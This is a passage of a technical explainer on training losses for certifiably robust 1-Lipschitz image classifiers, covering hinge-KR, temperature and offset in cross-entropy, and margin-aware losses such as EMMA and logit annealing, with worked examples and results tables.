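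The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁ between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is mass times the distance it travels. Kantorovich-Rubinstein (KR) duality states that

W₁(P₊, P₋) = the supremum, over all 1-Lipschitz f, of E₊[f] − E₋[f].

The proof of the upper bound is short. A transport plan pairs positive inputs x with negative inputs z. For any plan, E₊[f] − E₋[f] is the average of f(x) − f(z) over the pairs. If f is 1-Lipschitz, this is at most the average distance ‖x − z‖, so no score can exceed the smallest average distance over all plans. It is harder to prove that some score reaches this bound. Such a score must satisfy f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖ for each pair in an optimal plan.

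Without the Lipschitz constraint, multiplying f by ten would multiply the objective by ten, and training would diverge. Wasserstein GANs train an image generator against a network that tells real images from generated ones, and they use the same objective for that second network.

### A best average with a poor classifier

Four points on a line show what can go wrong. The negatives are at 0 (60% of the class) and 2 (40%), and the positives are at 1 (40%) and 3 (60%).

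The score f(x) = x averages 2.2 over the positives and 0.8 over the negatives, a difference of 1.4. No 1-Lipschitz score gives a larger difference, because a transport plan can carry the positives onto the negatives by moving mass an average distance of 1.4. The plan moves a mass of 0.4 from 1 to 0, 0.4 from 3 to 2, and 0.2 from 3 to 0.

Adding a constant to f leaves the difference unchanged, so the objective doesn't determine the threshold. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and gives 80% accuracy. Serrurier and colleagues put the threshold midway between the two class averages. Here that is 1.5, which gives only 60% accuracy.

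A zigzag score, which alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 with slopes of 1 and −1, classifies every point correctly but reaches a difference of only 1.0.

| Input | Label | Share of its class | Signed radius, f(x) = x − 1.5 | Signed radius, zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | positive | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | negative | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | positive | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

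The straight line has the higher average radius because it adds 1.0 to the radius of the outer points, which are 60% of the data, and subtracts 1.0 from that of the inner 40%. The average rises even though the subtraction turns correct predictions into errors.

*Pay attention to your loss* proves that worse cases exist. For some pairs of non-overlapping classes on a line, every KR maximiser has an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%. Serrurier and colleagues saw the milder effect on the two-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents that are easy to separate. After training with the KR objective, the scores of the two classes still overlapped.

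The hinge loss alone fails in the same way if its margin is too large. With a required margin of 1.5 on the four points, the zigzag has an average loss of 1.0, while x − 1.5 has an average loss of 0.8, the lowest that any 1-Lipschitz score can reach.

### Combining the two

The hinge-KR loss of Serrurier and colleagues adds a hinge term with weight λ and margin m to the KR objective:

−(E₊[f] − E₋[f]) + λ · E[max(0, m − y · f)].

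With m = 0.5 and equally common classes, the zigzag meets the margin everywhere, so its loss is −1.0. The line x − 1.5 falls short of the margin by 1.0 at both inner points, which hold 40% of the data, so its loss is −1.4 + 0.4λ. The zigzag has the lower loss once λ exceeds 1.

This is because, with equally common classes, the KR term pushes every signed radius up equally, however large it already is. The hinge term adds a push for examples short of the margin, so they are pushed 1 + λ/2 times as hard as the others. At λ = 1, the total push on the inner points is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, equal to the total on the outer points.

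Serrurier and colleagues prove that the combined problem is still the dual of a transport problem. The ordinary problem moves exactly the mass at each input, while the modified one, with equal classes, can move up to 1 + λ/2 times that mass, and each extra unit subtracts 2m from the transport cost. (The theorem as printed adds this term, but the paper's later proof for separable classes subtracts it.) The subtraction favours close pairs from opposite classes, which are the hardest to classify.

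On the four points with λ = 1, each inner point can transport a mass of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The plan can then move 0.6 between 0 and 1 and 0.6 between 2 and 3, with no need for the long move from 3 to 0. The distance term is 1.2, and the extra mass of 0.2 reduces the total by 0.2, to 1.0, which equals the zigzag's score.

Accuracy depends on both the margin m and the weight λ. Serrurier and colleagues state that if the classes lie more than 2m apart, the optimal score meets the margin everywhere for any λ ≥ 0. The four points are a counterexample for small λ. With m = 0.45 the classes are far enough apart, but at λ = 0.5 the line has a loss of −1.21, lower than any perfect classifier can reach, so λ must be large enough. The margin must also be small enough, because at m = 1.5 the line minimises both terms at once and no value of λ helps.

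At λ = 0 only the KR term remains, and as λ grows the loss approaches a plain hinge loss. Between these extremes, λ sets how much the radius on easy examples can shrink in exchange for correcting one hard example. Unlike the hinge loss, the KR term still rewards increasing margins beyond m.

### More than two classes

Serrurier and colleagues extend the loss to q classes by training one score per class to separate that class from the others. The scores share all layers but the last, whose rows each have length 1, so each score is 1-Lipschitz. The certified radius is half the gap between the two highest scores. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between each pair of scores often gives a larger radius.

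Unlike the hinge term that Anil and colleagues used, this one depends on each score and not only on the differences between scores. It is zero only when the true class scores at least m and every other class scores at most −m. With m = 0.5, the running example's logits incur a penalty of 3.0 + 1.5 = 4.5, although the prediction is correct and has a comfortable margin. Subtracting 3.25 from all three logits gives 0.75, −0.75 and −2.25, which removes the penalty without changing the prediction or the radius. The last layer can learn this shift.

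The extension worked poorly with many classes. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, list the causes:

- A batch may contain few or no positive examples for some classes, which slows training.
- The true class's score counts for less and less against the others as their number grows.
- The loss depends on the batch size, because it takes its averages over the batch.

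The new loss replaces the sum over wrong classes with an average weighted by a softmax over their scores. When the parameter α is small, all wrong classes get similar weight, and when it is large, most of the weight goes to the highest-scoring one. The new loss also computes the KR term separately for each picture. On FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes), accuracy rose from 72.2% with the old loss to 88.6% with the new one, compared with 88.5% for an unconstrained network. The paper acknowledges that the gain in accuracy came with a loss of robustness.

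On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, they set λ to 500 and m to 0.05. The gradient on a true-class score is then 501 times as large when the score is short of the margin as when it is past it, so the loss is close to a plain hinge. The required radius of 0.05 is about a third of 36/255, and probably much smaller on the usual [0, 1] scale, since the preprocessing did not rescale pixel values. The network's clean accuracy was 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters, against 75% for an unconstrained network of the original size. On a two-class task, cats against dogs, the constrained network reached 96% and the unconstrained one 98%. Training took three to six times as long as for unconstrained networks.

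### Gradients that point along the transport plan

In the modified transport problem, the plan moves at least the full mass of every input, and the optimal score f differs between paired inputs by the distance between them. The gradient of f therefore has length 1 and points along the line joining them. Serrurier and colleagues proved in 2022 that the input paired with x is x − t∇f(x) for some number t, which is positive for one class and negative for the other.

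If the optimal score also classifies every point correctly, it must cross zero between an input x and its partner. The score changes by 1 per unit of distance along the way, so it reaches zero after a distance of exactly |f(x)|, at the point x − f(x)∇f(x). No boundary point can be closer, because f is 1-Lipschitz. The certified radius is therefore exact, and a single gradient step finds the nearest adversarial example. In the zigzag, the input 0 has a score of −0.5 and a slope of 1, so the boundary is at 0.5, and the input's partner is further along at 1. With the hinge loss alone, an input past the margin need not transport any mass, so nothing fixes the slope around it.

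A network can come close to this optimum only if its gradient can have length 1. Anil and colleagues prove that a network with weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and with ReLU or any other increasing function applied to each number separately as its activation, must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. They proposed replacing these activations with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within each group. MinMax is GroupSort with groups of two.

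They compared activations by training networks on the KR objective with pairs of distributions whose true distance is 1. With 512-dimensional inputs and three layers, ReLU networks reached 0.46, MinMax networks 0.72 and networks that sort each whole layer 1.00. They then estimated the distance between CIFAR-10 and the output of an image generator trained on it. Orthogonal ReLU networks gave 1.39, and sorting in groups of nine gave 2.23. Every 1-Lipschitz score gives a lower bound on the true distance, so 2.23 is the closer estimate.

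The claim that trained image classifiers follow transport routes has less support from experiments than from theory. In 2022, Serrurier and colleagues trained a network to separate two classes arranged as concentric snowflake curves, and the points x − f(x)∇f(x) fell on the learned boundary. For images, they tested whether the gradient explains the prediction. They measured the correlation between the importance that the gradient assigns to pixels and the drop in the score when noise replaces those pixels. On ImageNet, it was 0.240 for the hinge-KR network and 0.004 for the unconstrained one. The hinge-KR network's gradients also matched the regions that people consider important better than those of more than 100 other networks.

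These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the unconstrained networks used ReLU and batch normalisation as well as cross-entropy. The measures test explanations and do not compare the gradients with a computed transport plan. When the researchers moved pictures along the gradient, the changes were easy to interpret for clothing and faces but less clear for ImageNet. The researchers suggest that a transport plan for every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes may be hard to define.

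### How the losses compare

Serrurier and colleagues (2021) compared losses on networks with the same layer sizes. One task was to detect eyeglasses in 128 × 128 photographs of faces, with λ = 50 and m = 1 for hinge-KR. They built the hinge, cross-entropy and hinge-KR networks to preserve gradient length, and trained a fourth network on adversarial examples without a Lipschitz constraint. The table gives each network's clean accuracy and its lowest accuracy under any one of three attacks, in per cent.

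| Training | Clean | ℓ2 size 2 | ℓ2 size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| Hinge | 97.2 | 80.8 | 29.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 94.5 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Hinge-KR | 96.1 | 87.4 | 56.4 |

At the larger size, hinge-KR's accuracy under attack is 27 points higher than the plain hinge's, and its clean accuracy is about one point lower. This fits the theory, since only the KR term rewards radii well beyond m. But the attacks covered only 500 images, and accuracy under attack is not certified accuracy. The method also divides each convolution by an estimate of its stretching factor that, according to the paper, is not a strict upper bound, so a radius computed from these scores is not guaranteed.

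The cross-entropy in this comparison was a weak baseline because it had no offset and no tuned temperature. *Pay attention to your loss* varied the settings of all three losses on small 1-Lipschitz networks for CIFAR-10, with 0.4 million parameters each. Each loss could trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, and with the right settings a network reached 88.2% clean accuracy. Cross-entropy also depended heavily on its settings, and it approaches the KR objective at a very high temperature.

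The better evidence on certified accuracy concerns the plain hinge loss. The BCOP and Cayley networks both used it, and in 2021 they certified about as much of CIFAR-10 as networks with an abstain class. The networks also differed in ways other than their losses, so this shows only that the hinge loss was competitive at the time.

Later work on certified accuracy has mostly used cross-entropy. Brau and colleagues attribute higher certified accuracy at large radii to the version with an offset and a temperature. In its review of training losses, their 2026 tutorial covers the hinge loss, that version of cross-entropy, the abstain class and two refinements, but not hinge-KR. It discusses KR duality under uses other than certification, such as image reconstruction. There, a 1-Lipschitz network learns to separate real images from crude reconstructions, and the reconstruction algorithm then searches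 for an image that fits the measurements and that the network scores as real.

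## How do temperature and offset trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy?

The cross-entropy in most later work on certified accuracy has two extra settings, an offset m and a temperature t. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, wrote it as

loss = t · CE(softmax((F − m · e_y) / t), y),

where F is the list of logits, y the true class, e_y the vector with a 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere, and CE the cross-entropy. The formula subtracts m from the true class's logit, divides every logit by t and then applies the ordinary loss. Written out, it is

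t · log(1 + Σ_j exp((m − (F_y − F_j)) / t)),

with the sum over the other classes. At t = 1 and m = √2 · c · L, this is the loss of Lipschitz-margin training.

The usual offset is m = √2 · L · ε, the margin that a prediction must exceed to be certified at radius ε. After m is subtracted from the true class's score, that class still has the highest score exactly when the certificate holds. Prach and Lampert chose m = √2 and a temperature of t = 1/4 for their 1-Lipschitz networks. This offset corresponds to a radius of 1, about seven times the usual test radius of 36/255.

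The temperature sets how gradually the loss loses interest in a picture as its margin grows. With two classes and Prach and Lampert's settings, the loss pushes the true logit up with a strength of 0.98 at a margin of 0.5, 0.5 at a margin of √2 and 0.02 at a margin of 2.33. A higher t stretches this transition. The factor t in front of the loss keeps the strongest push at 1 whatever the temperature. *Pay attention to your loss* omits this factor, so its experiments had to lower the learning rate whenever they lowered the temperature. (It writes the temperature as a multiplier τ = 1/t and uses no offset. The figures below are converted to t.)

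### Very low and very high temperatures

For any C numbers a₁, …, a_C, the value of t · log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ/t) lies between the largest number and the largest number plus t · log C. Here the numbers are 0 for the true class and m − (F_y − F_j) for each other class j. The largest is max(0, m − M), where M is the logit margin, so the loss becomes the hinge loss on the highest-scoring wrong class as t → 0. In the running example, with logits 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 and L = 1, the limit is 0 at ε = 0.5 and 0.20 at ε = 1.2, which matches the hinge values found earlier.

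As t → ∞, exp(a/t) approaches 1 + a/t, and the loss approaches

t · log C + (mean logit − F_y) + m · (C − 1)/C.

The first and last terms don't depend on the weights, so training minimises the mean logit minus the true logit, and the offset has no effect. In the example, this objective is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5 for every ε. With two classes, it is minus half the lead of the true class, which gives the Kantorovich-Rubinstein objective, up to scale, when the classes are equally common. With more classes, the objective can also decrease without increasing the certified radius. If the third logit dropped from 1.0 to −2.0, the objective would fall to −2.5, but the radius would still be 1.06.

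The table shows the forces on the example's logits between these limits, for m = √2. The margin of 1.5 is just above the required 1.41.

| Temperature | True class, up | Runner-up, down | Third class, down |
|---|---|---|---|
| t → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| t → ∞ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A low temperature concentrates training on images that fall short of the margin. At a high temperature, images that are already safe affect the weights almost as much as misclassified ones, which is the weakness of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein objective.

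### Temperature as a Lipschitz constant

If F is 1-Lipschitz, the logits F/t that enter the softmax have a Lipschitz constant of up to 1/t. The offset becomes m/t = √2 · (1/t) · ε, the right offset for a network with that constant. Training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature t is therefore the same as training a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1/t at temperature 1. At t = 1/4, the example's logits become 16, 10 and 4 with L = 4, and the certified radius is still 6/(√2 · 4) = 1.06.

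Leaving t at its default of 1 is therefore often a poor choice. An image certified at a radius of exactly 36/255 by a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of 0.2. With two classes, no offset and t = 1, the softmax gives its true class a probability of 0.55, barely above the 0.50 it gives an image on the decision boundary. At t = 1/16, the probability for the certified image rises to 0.96.

Temperature has little lasting effect in an unconstrained network, because the weights can grow or shrink to cancel it. *Pay attention to your loss* proves that if such a network drives its cross-entropy towards zero on pictures with different labels, its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit, because the gap between the pictures' scores has to keep growing while the distance between them stays the same. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the largest spectral norm of any layer grew about fivefold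 in 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed near 99%. Training therefore moves an unconstrained network towards the low-temperature end of the trade-off.

### Is the constraint or the loss to blame for low accuracy?

*Pay attention to your loss* argues that the Lipschitz constraint, often blamed for the modest accuracy of these networks, excludes no classifier, because dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant changes neither its predictions nor its true robustness. The constraint only fixes the scale of the scores, and the loss settings then determine whether training favours accuracy or large margins.

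In one of the paper's experiments, networks with two orthogonal layers of 1,024 neurons and a normalised output layer were trained on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels. With cross-entropy at t = 1/256, the network fitted 99.9% of the training pictures and certified 38.2% of them at 36/255. With the hinge-KR loss, the same architecture fitted 99.8% and certified 91%. Accuracy on new pictures was 1%, the level of chance, so the experiment measures capacity rather than generalisation. Both networks had the same constraint and almost the same training accuracy, so the difference in certified accuracy comes from the loss.

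A sweep on the real CIFAR-10 labels is more relevant to practice. The network had 1.6 million parameters and trained without data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), which partly explains the low accuracy throughout. All figures are percentages.

| Temperature | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Under PGD, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Under PGD, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
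| 1/8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 1/4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 1/2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy varies a lot with temperature. Raising t from 1/8 to 1/4 lowers clean accuracy by less than a point and raises certified accuracy at 36/255 by 12 points, while raising it from 2 to 4 lowers every accuracy in the table. Part of the gain in certified accuracy comes from tighter certificates rather than more robust networks. Between t = 1/8 and 1/4, accuracy under attack rises by only about 4 points, and the gap between attacked and certified accuracy at 36/255 shrinks from 22 points at the lowest temperature to 2.5 at the highest.

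The best temperature also depends on the amount of data. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was highest at t = 1 with 2% of the training images, and at t = 1/2 with all of them. Extra data helped much more at low temperatures. Going from 2% to 100% of the images raised clean accuracy by 25 points at t = 1/8 and by 7 points at t = 4.

These results support a slightly narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The loss selects a point on the trade-off curve, but the network and the data determine where the curve lies. On Fashion-MNIST, wider networks had both higher accuracy and larger average margins. The paper concludes that researchers should compare whole curves, because a single training run per method can't show which method is better.

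### The AOL network

Prach and Lampert's own results support that advice. Their almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers multiply column i of an unconstrained matrix P by (Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij)^(−1/2), which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. If the columns are far from orthogonal, this scaling shrinks the layer's output, so training moves towards nearly orthogonal matrices.

The largest AOL network reached 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy of 64.0% at radius 36/255, 56.4% at 72/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. The strongest network it was compared with used orthogonal convolutions from Singla, Singla and Feizi, and was trained with a loss that also rewards margins, but less strongly. That network had 76.4% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 63.0%, 48.5% and 35.5% at the same radii. The AOL network's clean accuracy was 4.8 points lower, but its certified accuracy was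 one point higher at the smallest radius and 13.5 points higher at the largest.

To see how much of this came from the loss, Prach and Lampert fixed the architecture of their smallest network and changed m and t together.

| Radius set by m | t | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
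| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The second row is close to the rival's results in every column, with one point more clean accuracy and 2.5 points less certified accuracy at 108/255. The AOL network's large advantage disappears at similar clean accuracy, so most of it must have come from the loss rather than the layers.

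The best training radius in this sweep is always larger than the test radius. It is 1/4 for a test radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 4 for a test radius of 1. The grid is coarse, but the pattern makes sense if margins are smaller on test images than on training images, because the network would then need to be trained with a larger radius than the one used at test time.

Multiplying m and t by the same factor c is equivalent to keeping both fixed and giving the network a Lipschitz constant of 1/c. The sweep therefore varies only this constant, from 16 in the first row to 1/16 in the last, so it can't show whether the offset or the temperature matters more.

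### Matching the loss to the width of the margin

In networks whose Lipschitz constant L isn't fixed, L changes during training, so a fixed temperature has a different effect at every step. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) argues that this harms losses such as the abstain-class loss of Leino and colleagues. As training lowers the constant, the scores shrink, but the softmax curve keeps its width, so many images stay inside the margin. The pressure to lower the constant also makes the decision boundary too smooth to fit the data.

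Their calibrated loss divides the score by its current Lipschitz bound K before doing anything else. For two classes, with label y = ±1 and score f, it is

−log h((y · f/K − ε) / σ), with h(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Since y · f/K is the certified radius, negated if the prediction is wrong, the loss depends only on the radius and not on the scale of the network. The width σ is tied to ε by

σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

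With this width, and before subtracting the offset, the curve h rises from p at a radius of −ε to 1 − p at +ε. Losch and colleagues call p the slack. A larger p widens the curve and makes the loss more tolerant of pictures inside the margin. With ε = 0.15 and p = 0.15, σ is 0.086 and the steepness 1/σ is 11.6. With more than two classes, the method treats every pair of classes this way. However, the printed formula uses an offset of 2ε, which requires twice the radius.

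The "large Lipschitz constants" in the title refer to both the network's constant K and the steepness 1/σ. K can be very large because the loss divides by it, and a small penalty on K² only stops it from growing indefinitely. One CIFAR-10 network with a K of 709 had a certified accuracy of 61.3% at radius 36/255, whereas Leino and colleagues reported a constant of 15.8 and a certified accuracy of 58.4% for the same architecture. The slack controls the steepness 1/σ, which limits how sharply the classifier can change.

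Losch and colleagues then replaced the loss in several published CIFAR-10 networks and kept the rest of training largely the same. They report averages over nine runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 points or less.

| Network | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected layers | Abstain class | 77.4 | 59.6 | 24.8 |
| | Calibrated | 77.3 | 61.4 | 29.1 |
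| 20 orthogonal convolutions | Original | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| | Calibrated | 77.4 | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| 85 residual layers (CPL) | Original | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
| | Calibrated | 78.8 | 65.9 | 38.1 |
| 85 residual layers (SLL) | Prach and Lampert's | 73.3 | 65.8 | 51.3 |
| | Calibrated | 73.0 | 65.5 | 51.0 |

(The main results list 77.6% clean accuracy for the first calibrated network, but the nine runs average 77.3%.)

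The last pair is the most informative. The calibrated loss brought no gain there, because K doesn't change in a 1-Lipschitz network and the loss of Prach and Lampert already has a fixed width. The other gains should be discounted somewhat, because Losch and colleagues tuned ε and p until clean accuracy matched or beat the rival's, while most rivals appear at a single setting. For the first network, however, they compared the losses at radii from 0.15 to 1.25, and the calibrated loss had higher certified accuracy at every radius, by at least 3% in relative terms.

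They also added a temperature to the abstain-class loss. This left the steepness unchanged and had little or no effect on accuracy, as expected if the weights cancel the temperature.

### Choosing the two numbers

Losch and colleagues' experiments help separate the effects of offset and temperature. On CIFAR-10, raising the slack p from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy at 36/255 peaked at 61.9% for p = 0.4. Raising only the offset, from 0.15 to 0.2, had a smaller effect: certified accuracy rose by 0.6 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A grid of settings on Tiny-ImageNet, with one run per setting, suggests the same pattern.

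| ε | Slack p | Steepness | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 14.7 | 42.0 | 25.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 24.8 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7.4 | 37.1 | 25.7 | 12.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.005 | 8.0 | 37.5 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 7.6 | 37.2 | 25.9 | 12.0 |

The last three settings have nearly the same steepness and almost identical results, though their offsets differ by a factor of two. At the higher steepness, doubling ε moved about 1.5 points from clean accuracy to certified accuracy at 108/255. So the steepness, which is the inverse of the temperature, seems to determine most of the trade-off. This may be because an image's loss is roughly t · exp(m/t) · Σ_j exp(−(F_y − F_j)/t) once its margin exceeds m by several times t, so the offset multiplies the loss of all such images by the same factor and doesn't change their relative weight.

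There is no standard pair of values for temperature and offset. Prach and Lampert chose theirs on validation images. Brau and colleagues, in 2026, still give √2 · L · ε as the typical offset, and note that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further. Losch and colleagues used settings ranging from ε = 0.15 and p = 0.15 on a small CIFAR-10 network to ε = 1 and p = 0.00005 on the SLL network. For Tiny-ImageNet, they published two versions of one architecture. The version with ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01 had 39.8% clean accuracy and 10.7% certified accuracy at radius 108/255, while the version with ε = 1 and p = 0.025 had 33.5% and 13.8%.

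Gradually changing the temperature during training may take less computation than training a separate network for each value. *Pay attention to your loss* trained 12 networks on Fashion-MNIST for 200 passes through the data at a fixed temperature, then gradually halved or doubled it over another 200. Two networks that started at t = 1 and t = 1/4 and both finished at t = 1/2 reached 77.5% and 77.2% accuracy, and gave the same label to 93.5% of the validation images. A network's final position on the trade-off curve seemed to depend only on its final temperature, so one run with a slowly changing temperature could trace out much of the curve. Networks that finished at very low temperatures lagged behind the curve and needed a slower schedule.

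## Should every example and every rival class get the same margin?

A fixed offset requires the same margin for every training picture and against every rival class. Some pictures already have a much larger margin than required. Others may never reach the required one, because the distance between two pictures with different labels limits how large both their margins can be.

Suppose two such pictures are D apart and have margins M₁ and M₂ in a 1-Lipschitz network. The lead of the first picture's class over the second's is at least M₁ at the first picture and at most −M₂ at the second. That lead can change by at most √2 · D, so M₁ + M₂ ≤ √2 · D, and the two certified radii add up to at most D. If the pictures are 1 apart and the offset corresponds to a radius of 0.6, at least one picture must have a certified radius below 0.6, but the loss keeps pushing both margins up.

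Few benchmark images are that close together, and the distances between CIFAR-10 images would allow much larger radii than trained networks reach. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that no training image reached a margin above 2.0 (a radius of about 1.41), even when they strengthened a term that rewards large margins. They conclude that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and should not use it on images that already have enough margin.

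A theorem also supports this. It uses a loss that is 1 for a misclassified picture, 0 for one with a margin of at least τ, and linear in between. With high probability, the error rate on new pictures is at most the average loss over the training set, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the loss, plus a small sampling term. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random signs, and here it is at most L/τ times the average length of the inputs.

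At the margins in use, this bound is too loose to prove anything. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7, so with L = 1 and τ = 0.2 (the margin for a radius of 36/255), the bound on the complexity is about 140, while the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5. The case for uneven margins therefore rests on experiments.

### A separate radius for each rival

Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), from Hu and colleagues, gives each rival class its own offset and changes it as training proceeds. Let y be the true class and K_yi the class-pair bound for classes y and i. The loss is

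−log( exp(F_y) / Σ_i exp(F_i + ε_i · K_yi) ),

where the sum covers every class, not only the nearest rival, and the true class gets no offset. For each picture, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the radius κ_i = (F_y − F_i)/K_yi at which the picture is currently certified against each rival i.
2. It sets ε_i to κ_i, but to 0 if κ_i is negative and to the target radius ε if κ_i is larger than ε.
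3. It adds ε_i · K_yi to each rival's logit and applies the cross-entropy, treating ε_i as a constant when it computes gradients.

Holding ε_i constant is essential. If κ_i lies between 0 and ε, then F_i + κ_i · K_yi equals F_y exactly, so the rival's logit would otherwise cancel out and training could not lower it. With ε_i constant, the loss has the same value, but minimizing it still pushes F_i and K_yi down.

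In the running example, with logits 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 and L = 1, every pair constant is √2. The picture is certified up to radius 1.06 against the runner-up and 2.12 against the third class. At ε = 0.5, EMMA gives both rivals the full offset, so its loss is the same as with a fixed offset, 0.44. At ε = 1.2, EMMA gives the runner-up an offset of only 1.5, which brings it level with the true class at 4.0, and gives the third class the full 1.70. The loss is 0.82, compared with 0.91 for the fixed offset.

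Lipschitz-margin training also reduces the offset for images that fall short of the required margin, but it scales the offset by the same factor for every rival class. EMMA adjusts the offset separately for each rival class and replaces √2 · L with the Lipschitz bound for that class pair.

Hu and colleagues also change ε during training. For a test radius of 36/255, ε starts at a tenth of that radius, rises linearly to twice the radius by halfway through training, and stays there. Certification at test time still uses the abstain logit.

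### Less push on pictures with ample margin

Lai and colleagues start from the opposite problem, images that already have a large margin. An earlier loss by Singla, Singla and Feizi subtracted γ · max(0, M) from the cross-entropy, where M is the logit margin. This pushes up the margin of every correctly classified image with constant strength γ, however large the margin already is, much like the Kantorovich-Rubinstein term. Lai and colleagues object that the push starts abruptly at M = 0, and that the gradient grows without limit as the true class's probability approaches 1. The second objection doesn't hold for the gradient with respect to the margin, which has constant size γ.

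Their logit annealing loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the true class's softmax probability, computed with an offset ξ and a temperature T as in the loss of Prach and Lampert, which is the case β = 0. The extra factor (1 − p)^β, which comes from the focal loss, a loss that plays down easy examples, shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. In a 1-Lipschitz network, this offset corresponds to a radius of 1.41, ten times the standard test radius.

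The table compares the three losses at ε = 1.2 (an offset of 1.70), with T = 1 and β = 5. Besides the running example, it includes the same picture with its true logit raised to 5.0, and a picture with the original logits whose true class is the third. The numbers measure how strongly each loss pushes the true logit up and, where L can change, pushes L down.

| Picture | Margin | True logit, fixed offset | True logit, EMMA | True logit, annealing | L, fixed offset | L, EMMA |
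|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True logit raised to 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Running example | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Third class is the true one | −3.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 1.68 | 0 |

EMMA and annealing correct different faults. With a fixed offset, the badly misclassified picture pushes L down harder than any other, although a smaller L would not correct its prediction. EMMA removes that pressure and treats the picture as ordinary cross-entropy would. It doesn't change the pressure from the picture that is already certified, which stays at 0.35.

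Annealing gives the certified picture almost no push, but it gives the misclassified picture about six times the push of the running example, compared with 1.7 times for the fixed offset. If the model can't learn the misclassified picture, because it is mislabelled or for some other reason, much of the freed capacity may be wasted on it.

Annealing and EMMA can be combined. Lai and colleagues' BRONet has orthogonal layers except for an unconstrained first layer, so they used annealing for the margins and EMMA to control that layer.

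### Maximising the radius itself

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* leaves the logits alone and adds the certified radius R to the loss as a separate term:

cross-entropy − λ · R_soft, if the picture is correctly classified and R ≤ r₀,

and the cross-entropy alone otherwise. The radius term therefore disappears both for misclassified pictures and for those certified beyond r₀.

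R is the smallest value of (F_y − F_i)/K_yi over the rivals, and R_soft is a smooth version that takes account of all of them:

R_soft = −(1/t) · log Σ_i exp(−t · (F_y − F_i)/K_yi).

It never exceeds R and falls short of it by at most log(C − 1)/t, where C is the number of classes. In the running example with t = 5, both it and R are 1.06. The example would get a radius term with the setting for handwritten digits, r₀ = 2.2, but not with the CIFAR-10 setting, r₀ = 0.2.

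Unlike the Lipschitz-margin loss, the radius term stays the same when the logits and L double together, although the cross-entropy beside it still falls.

The method also needs good values for K_yi, since an overestimate makes the penalty too strong. Its bound, LipLT, uses the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. ReLU(v) equals v/2 + |v|/2, so half of each activation is linear and can be merged with the neighbouring layers. For two layers with weights W₀ and W₁, this gives

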